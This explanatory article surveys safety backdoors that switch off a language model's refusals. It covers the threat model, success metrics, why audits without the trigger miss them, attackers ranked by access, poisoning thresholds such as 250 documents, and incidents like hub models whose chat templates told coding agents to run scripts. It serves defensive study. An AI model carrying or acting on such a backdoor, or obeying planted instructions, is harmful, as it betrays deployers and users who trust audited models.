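# Backdoors that remove a language model's safety alignment: threat model and defences

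## What is a backdoor that removes safety alignment?

A safety backdoor is a hidden rule in a language model that switches off the model's safety alignment when the input meets a particular condition, called the trigger. Safety alignment is the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests while helping with ordinary ones. Without the trigger, the model refuses harmful requests as its developer intended. The trigger can be a phrase, a date, a topic or some other pattern, and normally only the attacker knows it, so the model looks safe to anyone else who tests it. In *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in eight models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and reached an average success rate of 93.9%.

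### How a model learns to refuse

A language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time. Its weights, or parameters, are the billions of numbers that set how strongly each part of the network acts on the next. Training changes the weights, but ordinary use does not. Activations are the values the network computes while processing a particular input, so they differ from prompt to prompt. A backdoor is stored in the weights and remains there until someone changes them, but it affects the model's output only when an input contains the trigger.

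Developers build such a model in stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection, much of it from the public web. The resulting base model has picked up grammar, facts and a good deal of harmful know-how, but it continues text more readily than it follows instructions. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. In this stage, called supervised fine-tuning, the dataset consists of prompts paired with example answers. Many developers then train the model on human preferences. People compare alternative answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses this sequence as the example pipeline in its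 taxonomy of attacks on AI systems.

Safety alignment happens mostly in the later stages of training. The developer shows the model harmful requests paired with replies that decline them, called refusals, and rewards it for refusing.

This training seems to leave the harmful knowledge in place. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an aligned model on 100 ordinary examples, after which it answered most harmful requests. They then ran the same prompts through the aligned version and copied its final-layer activations into the damaged one. This closed 96.9% of the gap between the two versions in how strongly they favoured a refusing first word over a complying one. On their account, the network still detects that a request is harmful, and a late step decides whether this leads to a refusal. They tested two model families at 7 and 8 billion parameters, so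 the result may not hold for much larger models. If it does, a backdoor needs to teach the model little beyond changing that late step under one condition.

### A rule with a condition

A model with a working safety backdoor refuses a harmful request x but answers x ⊕ t, the same request with the trigger t inserted. It answers harmless requests about as well as it did before the attack.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, similarly define a backdoor as a conditional mapping from trigger to behaviour. They note that triggers in the research literature have expanded from single words to topics, cues that cross languages and even numerical patterns that don't correspond to any text. Defenders therefore can't assume that there is a specific string to search for.

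The condition is what separates a safety backdoor from several other ways in which a model can end up answering harmful requests.

A jailbreak prompt is wording that gets an aligned model to answer something it would normally refuse. It exploits a weakness the model already has and leaves the weights unchanged, so a developer can look for such weaknesses in the existing model. A backdoor trigger works because somebody changed the weights, directly or through the training data, and it may have no effect on the original model. The two look alike to the user, and NIST describes a backdoor trigger as something that can act as a universal jailbreak. But an attacker needs only the ability to send prompts to use a jailbreak, while creating a backdoor requires some influence over the model's data or weights.

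Overt unalignment is fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals for every user. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20. This raised the share of harmful test requests that the model fully answered from 1.8% to 88.8%. Because the change doesn't depend on a trigger, a tester needs only a list of harmful requests to notice it.

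A model can also lose its safety alignment without an attacker. The same team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Three years later, Guo and colleagues found larger drops in safety on newer models. After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, one version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B went from answering none of the harmful test requests to 85.7% of them. Ten safety examples brought the rate back to 0%. Li and colleagues call this kind of loss "safety alignment drift" and distinguish it from backdoors because it needs no trigger. They add that a single attack can produce both a backdoor and drift.

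The boundary of what counts as a backdoor is less clear when the condition arises by accident. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports models that behave badly only in certain contexts because of something they learned incidentally in training. Such models are hard to distinguish from backdoored ones because behavioural tests can't show whether anyone planted the behaviour deliberately.

### What the attacker wants

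Cao, Cao and Chen (2023), in *Stealthy and Persistent Unalignment on Large Language Models via Backdoor Injections*, set out three goals for someone planting a safety backdoor:

- **Effectiveness.** With the trigger present, the model answers harmful requests, including ones that never appeared in the poisoned training data.
- **Stealth.** Without the trigger, the model refuses harmful requests and stays as useful as before, so that it passes a safety audit and somebody releases it.
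- **Persistence.** The rule survives re-alignment, which is renewed safety training of a model that may have lost its alignment.

In 2023, it already took little effort to remove a model's safety alignment without hiding the change. Cao and colleagues did this as a baseline by fine-tuning two of Meta's Llama-2-chat models and GPT-3.5 Turbo on harmful requests with answers. They tested each model on 300 requests from AdvBench, a public list of about 500, and on 50 more from a 2023 competition on detecting hidden behaviour in models (TDC). They then lightly re-aligned the models with 20 examples of harmful requests paired with refusals. For the Llama models, they added 400 ordinary conversations, which made the re-alignment more effective.

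Share of harmful test requests answered, from Cao and colleagues:

| Model | Test set | Original model | After overt unalignment | After light re-alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | AdvBench | 0% | 96.7% | 0% |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | AdvBench | 0.3% | 94% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | AdvBench | 4.7% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | TDC | 2% | 84% | 0% |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | TDC | 2% | 80% | 2% |
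| GPT-3.5 Turbo | TDC | 16% | 94% | 0% |

The attack worked almost completely, and light re-alignment then removed almost all of its effect. GPT-3.5 Turbo even ended up stricter than it started. Variations on the attack gave similar results. Blending ordinary conversations into the harmful data raised the AdvBench figures to between 99.7% and 100%, and light re-alignment again reduced them to 0%, with at most 6% left on TDC. Training directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers instead gave 96.7% on Llama-2-7b-chat, which fell to 6.7% after re-alignment.

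None of this matters to an attacker who wants a private tool. They can take an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify), strip its refusals and never show it to an auditor. Stealth and persistence matter to an attacker who wants other people to deploy the model. Those people will probably test it first, and an overtly unaligned model would fail. They may also give it more safety training whatever the tests show. Twenty training examples were enough to undo the overt attack, but some of the backdoors that Cao and colleagues later planted survived the same treatment.

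### How researchers measure it

Two rates describe most of what a safety backdoor does:

- Attack success rate = harmful requests answered with the trigger ÷ harmful requests tested with the trigger.
- Untriggered refusal rate = harmful requests refused without the trigger ÷ harmful requests tested without the trigger.

The attacker wants the model to answer most harmful requests when the trigger is present and refuse most of them when it is absent. An overtly unaligned model scores well on answering and close to zero on refusing, while a clean model does the reverse. Researchers, including Guo and colleagues, also use "attack success rate" for models that have no trigger, where it means the share of harmful requests that the model answers.

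Backdoors can also be measured by their precision, meaning how reliably the model behaves normally when a phrase resembles the trigger but doesn't match it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports this as near-trigger accuracy, the share of such inputs on which the model behaves normally. For a safety backdoor, normal behaviour means refusing. The paper first used the measure on a harmless backdoor that switched a model from English to German, and then on a safety backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where near-trigger accuracy stayed high.

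High near-trigger accuracy makes a trigger harder to find, because a close guess looks the same as a distant one. Some backdoors are less exact. Cao and colleagues deleted words at random from one many-word trigger and measured the attack success rate. It was 96.3% with the full trigger, 86.7% with a quarter of the words gone, 63.3% with half gone, and 8.3% with three quarters gone. A searcher who had recovered half of that trigger would have known that something was wrong.

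All of these rates depend on what the judge, usually another language model, counts as an answer. Cao and colleagues used a GPT-4 judge that counted a reply only if it contained detailed harmful content, so a bare promise to help didn't count. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 grade each reply from 1 to 5 and counted only the 5s. The number of test requests also matters, because a single request changes the rate by a third of a percentage point on a list of 300 and by two points on a list of 50. Small differences between papers, or between rows of the table above, therefore don't mean much.

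### An audit without the trigger

Suppose a tester gives 300 harmful requests to a model with a safety backdoor. The model answers 289 of them when the trigger is inserted and none when it is absent. The attack success rate is 289 ÷ 300, or 96.3%, and the untriggered refusal rate is 300 ÷ 300, or 100%. Cao and colleagues measured these rates on one backdoored version of Llama-2-7b-chat.

An auditor who lacks the trigger can test the backdoored model only with plain requests, and will find that it refuses all 300 harmful ones. The auditor can then say with 95% confidence that the rate of harmful answers is below about 1%, because a model with a rate of 1% or more would refuse all 300 less than 5% of the time. This bound applies only to requests like those in the test, so it doesn't cover requests that contain the trigger. The original Llama-2-7b-chat also refused all 300, so the audit would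 give the clean model and the backdoored one the same result. The overtly unaligned version, which answered 96.7% of the requests, would have failed within the first few.

Testing more prompts of the same sort doesn't help much. If one prompt in a million contained the trigger, a random sample of 300 would include it about 0.03% of the time. A sample of 300,000 would still miss it about three times in four, and a prompt with the trigger would reveal the backdoor only if it was also a harmful request.

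A backdoored model can appear safer than one without a backdoor. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 84% of the TDC requests before Cao and colleagues planted their backdoor and 100% afterwards when the trigger was absent, because training for stealth also reinforces ordinary refusals. Qi and colleagues had earlier planted a cruder backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then gave harmful answers to 63.3% of 330 requests with the trigger and 4.2% without it. The unmodified model gave harmful answers to 1.8%, about eight fewer answers than the backdoored model without the trigger. A version they fine-tuned on Alpaca, with no harmful intent, gave harmful answers to 31.8%, so an auditor who compared the two fine-tuned models only on requests without the trigger would have chosen the backdoored one.

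## Who could plant one, and at what point in a model's life?

An audit can miss a backdoor, so anyone deciding whether to trust a model also has to consider who could have changed it. For most language models, that includes many people the developer has never met.

In their survey, Li and colleagues sort attackers by what they can access. Some can slip examples into the training data, which is the most common assumption in the literature. Others can read and rewrite the weights. A third group publishes adapters, small files of extra weights that change a model's behaviour when a user loads them alongside it. The most restricted attackers can only upload data to a company's fine-tuning service and read what the resulting model writes. They also consider what attackers know about the model's eventual task, how the victim will train it, and the defences in place. Because the survey covers only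 fine-tuning, it has no category for someone who plants text on the web before a model exists.

### Publishers of web text

Anyone who can put a page online has a little influence over pretraining. They control their own text, but not whether a developer's crawler collects it, whether a filter throws it out, or what training follows. They need a rough idea of which sites developers collect months before the model appears. If the attack works, it reaches every user of every model trained on that text, including models from companies the attacker didn't target.

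A safety backdoor is harder to plant through web text because safety alignment comes later. The association the model learns from the poisoned text has to survive that training and then override the refusals it instils. Souly and colleagues planted their safety backdoor by fine-tuning a model that was already aligned, so their success doesn't show that web text alone would work.

Only the developer has much to inspect at this stage, because it holds the collected text, but it has to find a few unremarkable pages in an enormous collection. A company that later buys access to the model does not see any of that text.

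### Annotators and suppliers of training examples

The judgements of people who compare answers during preference training have a more direct effect on what the model refuses. *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a paper on removing safety backdoors, tested two models that Rando and Tramèr had backdoored at this stage. The attacker writes harmful prompts containing a hidden trigger and gives positive feedback when the model complies. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time.

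That attacker writes prompts as well as judging answers. An annotator who only ranks answers to other people's prompts can't insert an artificial trigger, and would have to rely on a topic or style that already occurs in them. The attacker's influence is also indirect, because the reward model combines many people's judgements before it shapes the language model. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the weights, but does need to know how the developer checks annotators' work. The developer can see who gave each label and, if several people judge the same pair, who keeps disagreeing with the others. Everyone who uses the finished model bears the harm.

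A supplier of fine-tuning data can plant a backdoor more directly, since they write both the request and the answer that the model learns to give. Li and colleagues point out that organisations often get such data through crowdsourcing or from open-source communities and find it hard to vet. The supplier needs to know that somebody will train on the dataset, and roughly for what purpose. Several companies may use the same dataset without knowing about one another. Each can read the examples but doesn't know which ones could plant the backdoor.

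A backdoor may also work in languages other than that of the poisoned examples. The survey describes work by He and colleagues in which poisoning one or two languages activated a backdoor in others, almost perfectly on some models. When Li's team tested such transfer on models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, it failed entirely. The risk therefore seems to depend heavily on the model, but a company that buys a German dataset for a multilingual product can't assume that the product's other languages are safe.

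Some attackers can poison fine-tuning data without supplying any of it. An agent is a model that can take actions, such as browsing or running commands, and developers train agents partly on recordings of agents at work. In a study summarised by Li's team, Boisvert and colleagues placed hidden markers in the environment where such recordings are made, so the recordings brought the poisoned behaviour into the dataset. Mainstream safety tools classified every poisoned sample as benign. The poisoned agents also became better at their tasks, which a developer would probably take as a sign that training had worked.

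### Customers of a fine-tuning service

Several companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model without giving them its weights. The customer controls the entire uploaded dataset and can query the resulting model, but can't change the training method beyond the settings on offer or alter the provider's checks.

A customer fine-tuning a model through a provider's service might plant a backdoor to evade the provider's safety checks. The customer could try to remove the model's refusals by uploading openly harmful examples, but according to Li and colleagues, providers can catch this by screening the data, intervening during training or testing the tuned model. A model that refuses harmful requests during the provider's tests and complies later is more likely to get through. Halawi and colleagues demonstrated this on GPT-4 through OpenAI's service. Their model refused ordinary harmful requests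 but answered them under a condition known to the customer, and it got past all four layers of defence the study considered. Murphy and colleagues later tested fine-tuning attacks on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and found that adding a backdoor made the attacks both stealthier and more severe on most of them.

A customer who plants a backdoor through a provider's fine-tuning service most needs to know how the provider tests. The provider is unusually well placed to detect the attack because it holds the weights, the uploaded data, the original model and a record of later use. The harm is usually narrower than with poisoned web text, because the tuned model serves one customer's account. It falls on whoever the customer targets, or on the customer's own users if the customer builds a product on the model.

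The customer can also be the victim, because a company that uploads a dataset it bought may unknowingly plant the supplier's backdoor in its own model. The company can then inspect only the data and the model's answers.

### Publishers of adapters and modified models

People share many models and adapters through public hubs such as Hugging Face. An attacker who publishes there controls everything in the file, and can choose the training data and the trigger, retrain until the backdoor works, and run public safety tests on the result before releasing it. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim, but does need to give people a reason to download the file, such as a good benchmark score or a familiar name.

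After downloading a model, users often fine-tune it, merge it with another, or quantise it (store its weights at lower precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware). Any of these changes might damage a backdoor, but some attacks rely on them. Li and colleagues describe one by Egashira and colleagues in which the published model behaves normally until the user quantises it, and then the malicious behaviour appears. In another, by Gloaguen and colleagues, the user's ordinary fine-tuning activates the behaviour, and the attacker doesn't need to know the user's data or settings. Experiments on the fine-tuning attack only covered models of up to 3 billion parameters, and the attack worked much less well when the user's task conflicted with the hidden behaviour. Both attacks are better described as related to safety backdoors than as examples of them, because a step in deployment activates them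 rather than something in the prompt. Even so, a clean test of the published file may not apply to the version that a company runs.

Adapters are a little easier to check for backdoors because a user can run the base model with and without the adapter and compare the results, assuming the base model is clean. This comparison isn't available for a complete model from its original developer, since a clean version may never have existed if that developer planted the backdoor.

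### Insiders with write access

An insider at a developer, or at a company that stores and serves models, can alter the weights after training and testing are finished. They need to know when the last check happens and how to change one behaviour without damaging others. In a demonstration called Lazarus, reported in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Microsoft researchers planted a backdoor by editing a few neurons without retraining. The researchers consider this kind of attack a risk for models that a company develops itself as well as for those it downloads.

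Weight-editing attacks that had worked on earlier models were much less effective on newer open models when Li and colleagues tested them under uniform conditions.

An intruder with stolen credentials can gain the same access as an employee. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion in July 2026 after which investigators had to work out which credentials the attacker had touched. An intrusion isn't evidence that anybody altered a model, but a hub stores files that many other organisations load.

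The developer is best placed to catch an insider who plants a backdoor, because it may have earlier copies of the weights and logs of who changed them. Its customers have neither, though the backdoor would harm them and their users.

### What a defender has to work with

Zeng and colleagues consider a defender who has just downloaded a model and can inspect or retrain its weights. The defender doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor, what the trigger looks like, where in the prompt it would go, or at which stage the attack happened. They also don't have the poisoned examples or a clean copy of the model for comparison.

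Defenders know how they want the model to behave, so they can write harmful requests paired with refusals, the same requests paired with the beginnings of compliant answers, and ordinary tasks that the model should still perform well. The paper's proposed defence uses only these three sets of examples.

Earlier work often gave the defender more help. Zeng and colleagues note that one detection competition told entrants how long the trigger was and where it appeared. In another, the best entries compared several models with the same base but different backdoors. Results obtained with such help don't carry over to a company that has only one suspicious model file.

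A clean original is sometimes available, despite the assumption that none exists. If a third party has modified a well-known open-weight model, the defender can often download the official version and compare the two. This does not work if the original developer is the suspect, or if someone has renamed the model and hidden its origin.

Many organisations can see much less than this. Li and colleagues rank defenders by access. Those with all the weights are at the top, followed by those who have only an adapter or can read the probabilities the model assigns to each next word, and then those who see only finished text. A business that pays for a hosted model is usually near the bottom. Even a defender with good access can guess the wrong kind of harm. According to the survey, a defence built around one harmful behaviour may fail, or make matters worse, when the backdoor produces another.

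### Why not use a model that never refuses?

An obvious objection is that someone who wants harmful text does not need a backdoor, because they can strip the refusals from an open-weight model.

Many attackers do not need a backdoor, and this is increasingly true. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, discusses a recent open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. An American developer had found that it could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, a US model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees estimate that stripping the Zhipu model's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. They also describe breaches at several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October 2026, in which, according to public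 reports, the attacker used an open-source tool powered by a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer.

Defenders also turn to open-weight models when commercial ones refuse. When Hugging Face investigated its July intrusion, commercial models refused to process the attack logs because their safeguards couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker, so the company used an open-weight model to analyse them.

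A backdoor still offers something extra in at least three situations.

One case is when the attacker wants a hosted model that is more capable than anything they can download. They can't get its weights, but they may be able to poison its training data or use its fine-tuning service. The value of a backdoor then depends on how far open models lag behind, and the Zhipu comparison suggests a lag of months in cybersecurity. An attacker who publishes poisoned web text could easily wait longer than that for a developer to train on it, and by then an open model might do the same job. A fine-tuning customer gets results much sooner, so they have a stronger reason to plant a backdoor. Either attacker may still run into the provider's output filters, and a working jailbreak prompt would take less effort than both routes.

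An attacker has much more reason to use a backdoor when the target is somebody else's agent. An unaligned model on the attacker's own computer can't read a victim's email or change a victim's code, but the victim's agent may have permission to do both. Microsoft's researchers make a similar point about Lazarus, that the agent acts with whatever access its owner gave it. The attacker doesn't even have to talk to the agent. Li and colleagues describe experiments by Wang and colleagues in which the agent came across the trigger while working, for example in an invisible part of a web page.

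Attackers can also hijack an agent without changing its weights by placing instructions in material it will read, which is called prompt injection. A safety backdoor would mainly help where the agent has learned to refuse such instructions, since the trigger would switch that refusal off. As agents get better at resisting prompt injection, planting a backdoor becomes more worthwhile by comparison.

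The remaining case is a model that people trust because it passed an audit. If a bank or hospital deploys it, anyone who knows the trigger can get harmful answers from a service its operator believes is safe, using the operator's computers and under the operator's name. The attacker wants access to that deployment, which a private copy of an unaligned model can't provide.

So the objection holds for an attacker who only wants text that open models can already produce, but it is weak for one who is targeting another organisation's permissions or reputation.

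### Exposure in late 2026

The number of organisations that run weights they didn't train has grown quickly. The joint House report, published on 20 November 2026 by the Republican chairs of the two committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, followed a seven-month investigation. It concludes that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy, and that much of this use is hard to track. Companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading American systems.

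The report examines three companies as "illustrative, not exhaustive" examples. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on infrastructure in the United States, and one assistant built on them handles roughly 80,000 interactions with guests and hosts a day. DoorDash has approved and deployed several families of Chinese models, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

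A safety backdoor could do more damage in a coding model than in a support assistant. A compromised support assistant could give a customer a harmful answer, but a coding model often works as an agent with access to source code and a command line. Users may also not know where the coding model came from, because the product carries Anysphere's name and not Moonshot's. The House Homeland Security Committee warns more generally that people can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

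Bot Mutiny reports that Airbnb and DoorDash had no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer and had not paid one. A company that downloads a free file has no contract under which to demand the training data or a clean earlier version. Its position is close to the one Zeng and colleagues assume.

Some critics think the concern about Chinese models is misplaced, but their arguments address data leaks and censorship better than backdoors. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, says the important question is who owns and operates the server, according to Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate*. This addresses the worry that data will leave for China, and Airbnb's American infrastructure is an example, but a backdoor is in the weights and works the same on any server. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argues that users can train censorship out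 of a model after its release, according to Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented in a major Chinese AI* (2026). Users can check for censorship by asking the model about a censored subject, but they can't easily tell whether retraining removed a backdoor if they don't know what triggers it.

The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), a press release, is evidence of exposure to a possible attack more than of an attack itself. Its fifth finding, that the behaviour of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect, reasonably describes how a backdoor would look but doesn't identify one. It says the investigation focused on where the models came from, how their developers trained them, whether they copied American systems, and how companies acquire them. One of its government sources, a 2026 joint advisory from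 the NSA, CISA and the FBI, is about that copying, not hidden triggers. Shopifreaks, relaying an August 2026 article by Viola Zhou in Rest of World, says that nobody had publicly documented a security backdoor in any major Chinese model.

The same exposure exists with models from any country. A stranger can modify an American open-weight model and upload it again just as easily.

### Demonstrations and incidents

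As of early December 2026, there seems to be no publicly documented case of an attacker using a safety backdoor against a deployed language model. Some writers suggest otherwise. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, calls backdoors "a well-established feature" of the open-weight landscape, but the research it cites for how they work is a laboratory result by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a post by the security vendor AISLE, claims that real attacks of this kind have happened. Its example is PoisonGPT, a demonstration whose creators doctored a model to state falsehoods and uploaded it to a public hub. This shows that a doctored model can get onto a hub, but it isn't evidence that criminals have put one there.

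Such attacks have become cheap to demonstrate. In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, fine-tuned an open-weight model until it reliably wrote code that attackers could exploit. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports that this took about an hour and cost under $100. The attack produced insecure code rather than a loss of refusals, but the attacker is in the same position as anyone who publishes a modified model. Microsoft has not seen the Lazarus technique used outside research. Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, told ITPro that the research justified preparation but that the "framing gets ahead of the evidence".

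The documented incidents on model hubs involve malware, which Microsoft distinguishes from learned backdoors. Malware is hostile code, in or around a model file, that runs on the user's computer, while a learned backdoor exists only in the weights. Ordinary virus scanning can find malware but can't detect a learned backdoor, because there is no hostile code to find.

In November 2026, Düzgün's *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* reported a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious models, about one repository in 650,000, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. The attackers had tampered with the chat template, a short script packaged with the model that the user's software applies to every prompt. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), two of the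 models carried a program for taking remote control of Windows computers. The other three contained instructions for coding agents to download and run a script whenever a user typed a certain common phrase.

The title of Düzgün's article overstates the number of victims by counting downloads as victims. The two models with the Windows program accounted for 1,946 of the downloads, but the attacker didn't add the part that launched it until 26 November, a day before the count, so earlier downloads contained the program but nothing to start it.

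The attack on coding agents has an effect similar to a backdoor's, because a particular input makes an agent act for the attacker. But the rule was in a readable script, where a scanner could find it. This kind of scan wouldn't detect a rule in the weights, so the low count is almost no evidence of how many learned backdoors are on the site. The attackers advertised all five models as "uncensored", so the people at risk were those looking for a model without refusals.

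A month earlier, Antipov (2026) had reported mass impersonation of well-known models on the same site in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*. One popular fake, posing as Alibaba's Qwen2, contained no neural network and mined cryptocurrency for the attacker. People evidently download files because they recognise the name, and the publisher of a backdoored model would depend on this.

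In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's widely used models were prone to writing flawed code when the prompt mentioned subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive. FDD's *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025) raises the possibility that this was intentional. Like a backdoor, this learned behaviour depends on a condition in the input, but it affects code quality rather than refusals, and political training could have produced it by accident. Behavioural tests alone can't determine whether it was intentional.

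The lack of confirmed cases is only weak reassurance. A triggered answer would look like a successful jailbreak to anyone reading the logs, so victims might not recognise an attack. Backdoors may also not have been worth the trouble so far, because stolen passwords, malware and unaligned open models already give most criminals what they want. They would become more worthwhile as more organisations give agents real permissions.

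The table compares the attackers' positions and the public evidence for each.

| Attacker | Controls | Needs to know | Who is harmed | What the defender can see | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher of web text | Their own pages | Which sites developers collect | Users of every model trained on the text | Developer: the collected text. Customers: answers only | Laboratory work on poisoning; no known safety backdoor in a deployed model |
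| Preference annotator | Their own labels, sometimes prompts | How the developer checks labels | All users of the model | Developer: labels and who gave them | Research models with success above 95% |
| Supplier of fine-tuning data | Some of the requests and answers | Who will train on the data, and for what | Users of each model trained on it | Buyer: the examples, but not which are poisoned | Research demonstrations |
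| Customer of a fine-tuning service | The whole uploaded dataset | How the provider screens and tests | The customer's targets or users | Provider: data, weights, original model and use | Demonstrations on commercial models, including GPT-4 |
| Publisher of an adapter or modified model | Everything in the file | What makes people download it | Adopters and their users | Adopter: weights, sometimes a clean base model | Demonstrations; real incidents involve malware |
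| Insider or intruder | The stored weights | How to edit them, and when checks end | Customers and their users | Developer: earlier copies and access logs | Microsoft's demonstration; no known use in an attack |

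## How much poisoned data does it take?

Web publishers, annotators and data suppliers control only part of what a developer trains on, so their chances of planting a backdoor depend on how much poisoned data it takes. Published figures range from a few dozen examples to hundreds of thousands of documents. The lowest come from fine-tuning, where researchers have repeatedly planted safety backdoors. Nobody seems to have shown that poisoned web text alone can create a backdoor that survives safety alignment.

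### Early estimates as percentages

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens (words and word fragments) of text that was 0.1% poisoned. After ordinary safety alignment, three of the four attacks they tested still had a measurable effect. One made models respond with gibberish to up to 100% of prompts containing a trigger. Another made models repeat private prompts, and the third made them favour chosen products or false facts.

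The fourth attack was a safety backdoor, and it failed. The team found no consistent evidence that the poisoned models were less safe than clean ones after alignment. The trigger still changed their output, often making it incoherent. The models were trained on only about 5% of the text in a full training run, and the team suspected that models trained on so little were too weak to learn such a complex behaviour.

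An attacker could plausibly poison 0.1% of a model's training data. Earlier research estimated that someone could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia in time for the changes to appear in the copies that developers download. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of one common training collection, so Zhang and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter up to 0.27% of that collection. But the same percentage is harder to reach in a larger training set because it requires more documents. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

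The gibberish attack still worked when poison made up only 0.001% of the training data, or about a million tokens. Every model was trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment couldn't show whether the percentage or the absolute amount of poison mattered.

### 250 documents

Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, designed an experiment to separate the two. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. For each combination, they trained three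 models with 100 poisoned documents, three with 250 and three with 500, for 72 models in total.

The backdoor worked at every model size tested with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Models also had to train on a similar number of poisoned documents before the backdoor worked, however much clean text lay between them.

A poisoned document contained about 1,680 tokens on average, so the attacker's contribution was small:

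- 250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 poisoned tokens.
- 420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.
- 420,000 ÷ 12 billion = 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's training text.

If the attacker had needed to poison 0.1% of the training data, the largest model would have required about 600 times as much poisoned text. But the result differs less from earlier work than that ratio suggests. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish attack worked with about a million poisoned tokens and had no clear effect with a tenth of that. The new threshold of 420,000 tokens lies between the two. The experiments on 72 models added evidence that the threshold barely changes as the model and its training set grow together.

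These backdoors made the models produce gibberish rather than answer harmful requests. The team measured success by perplexity, a score for how improbable a text is according to a language model, which rises sharply when the text turns into nonsense. An increase of 50 marked a noticeable breakdown, and the poisoned models showed increases of more than 200.

The researchers had a practical reason for choosing gibberish. A base model has no refusals for a backdoor to switch off, so testing a safety backdoor would have meant finishing pretraining and then aligning every model. The figure of 250 poisoned documents therefore applies to a much simpler behaviour in base models.

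### A backdoor that changes the language

Souly and colleagues ran a second set of pretraining experiments with their English-to-German backdoor. To save computing power, they resumed training from published intermediate versions of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. The backdoor again had similar success rates in models trained on the same number of poisoned examples, whatever the share.

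The one exception was that the attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them were in the same batch (the group of examples a model processes before each weight update). The team suspects that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the backdoor. Poisoned pages scattered across the web would rarely end up in the same batch, so the exception probably gives a developer little protection.

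The team then continued training on clean text alone, and the backdoor slowly weakened. The speed depended on how the poison had been mixed in, even though every version had started with nearly perfect success. In one run, the model at first also reacted to phrases that resembled the trigger. Clean training quickly removed these reactions while the real trigger still worked, so for a time the backdoor was harder to find by guessing.

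Souly and colleagues did not test whether pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training (instruction and safety training). In a small simulation, they taught the poisoned Pythia model to answer German prompts in English, which reduced the backdoor's success almost to zero. This is a weak test of real alignment, but it gives no reason to assume that 250 documents would leave a working backdoor in a finished chatbot.

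### Why more clean data helps so little

Most clean examples don't contain the trigger, so they teach the model little about how to respond when it appears. Adding more of them spaces the poisoned examples further apart but doesn't contradict them. The slow fading of backdoors under clean training suggests that clean data still dilutes the poison somewhat.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyses mathematically how strong a trigger must be, for a very simple classifier, when a fraction π of one class in the training data is poisoned. The trigger's strength, α, is how far it moves an input away from normal data.

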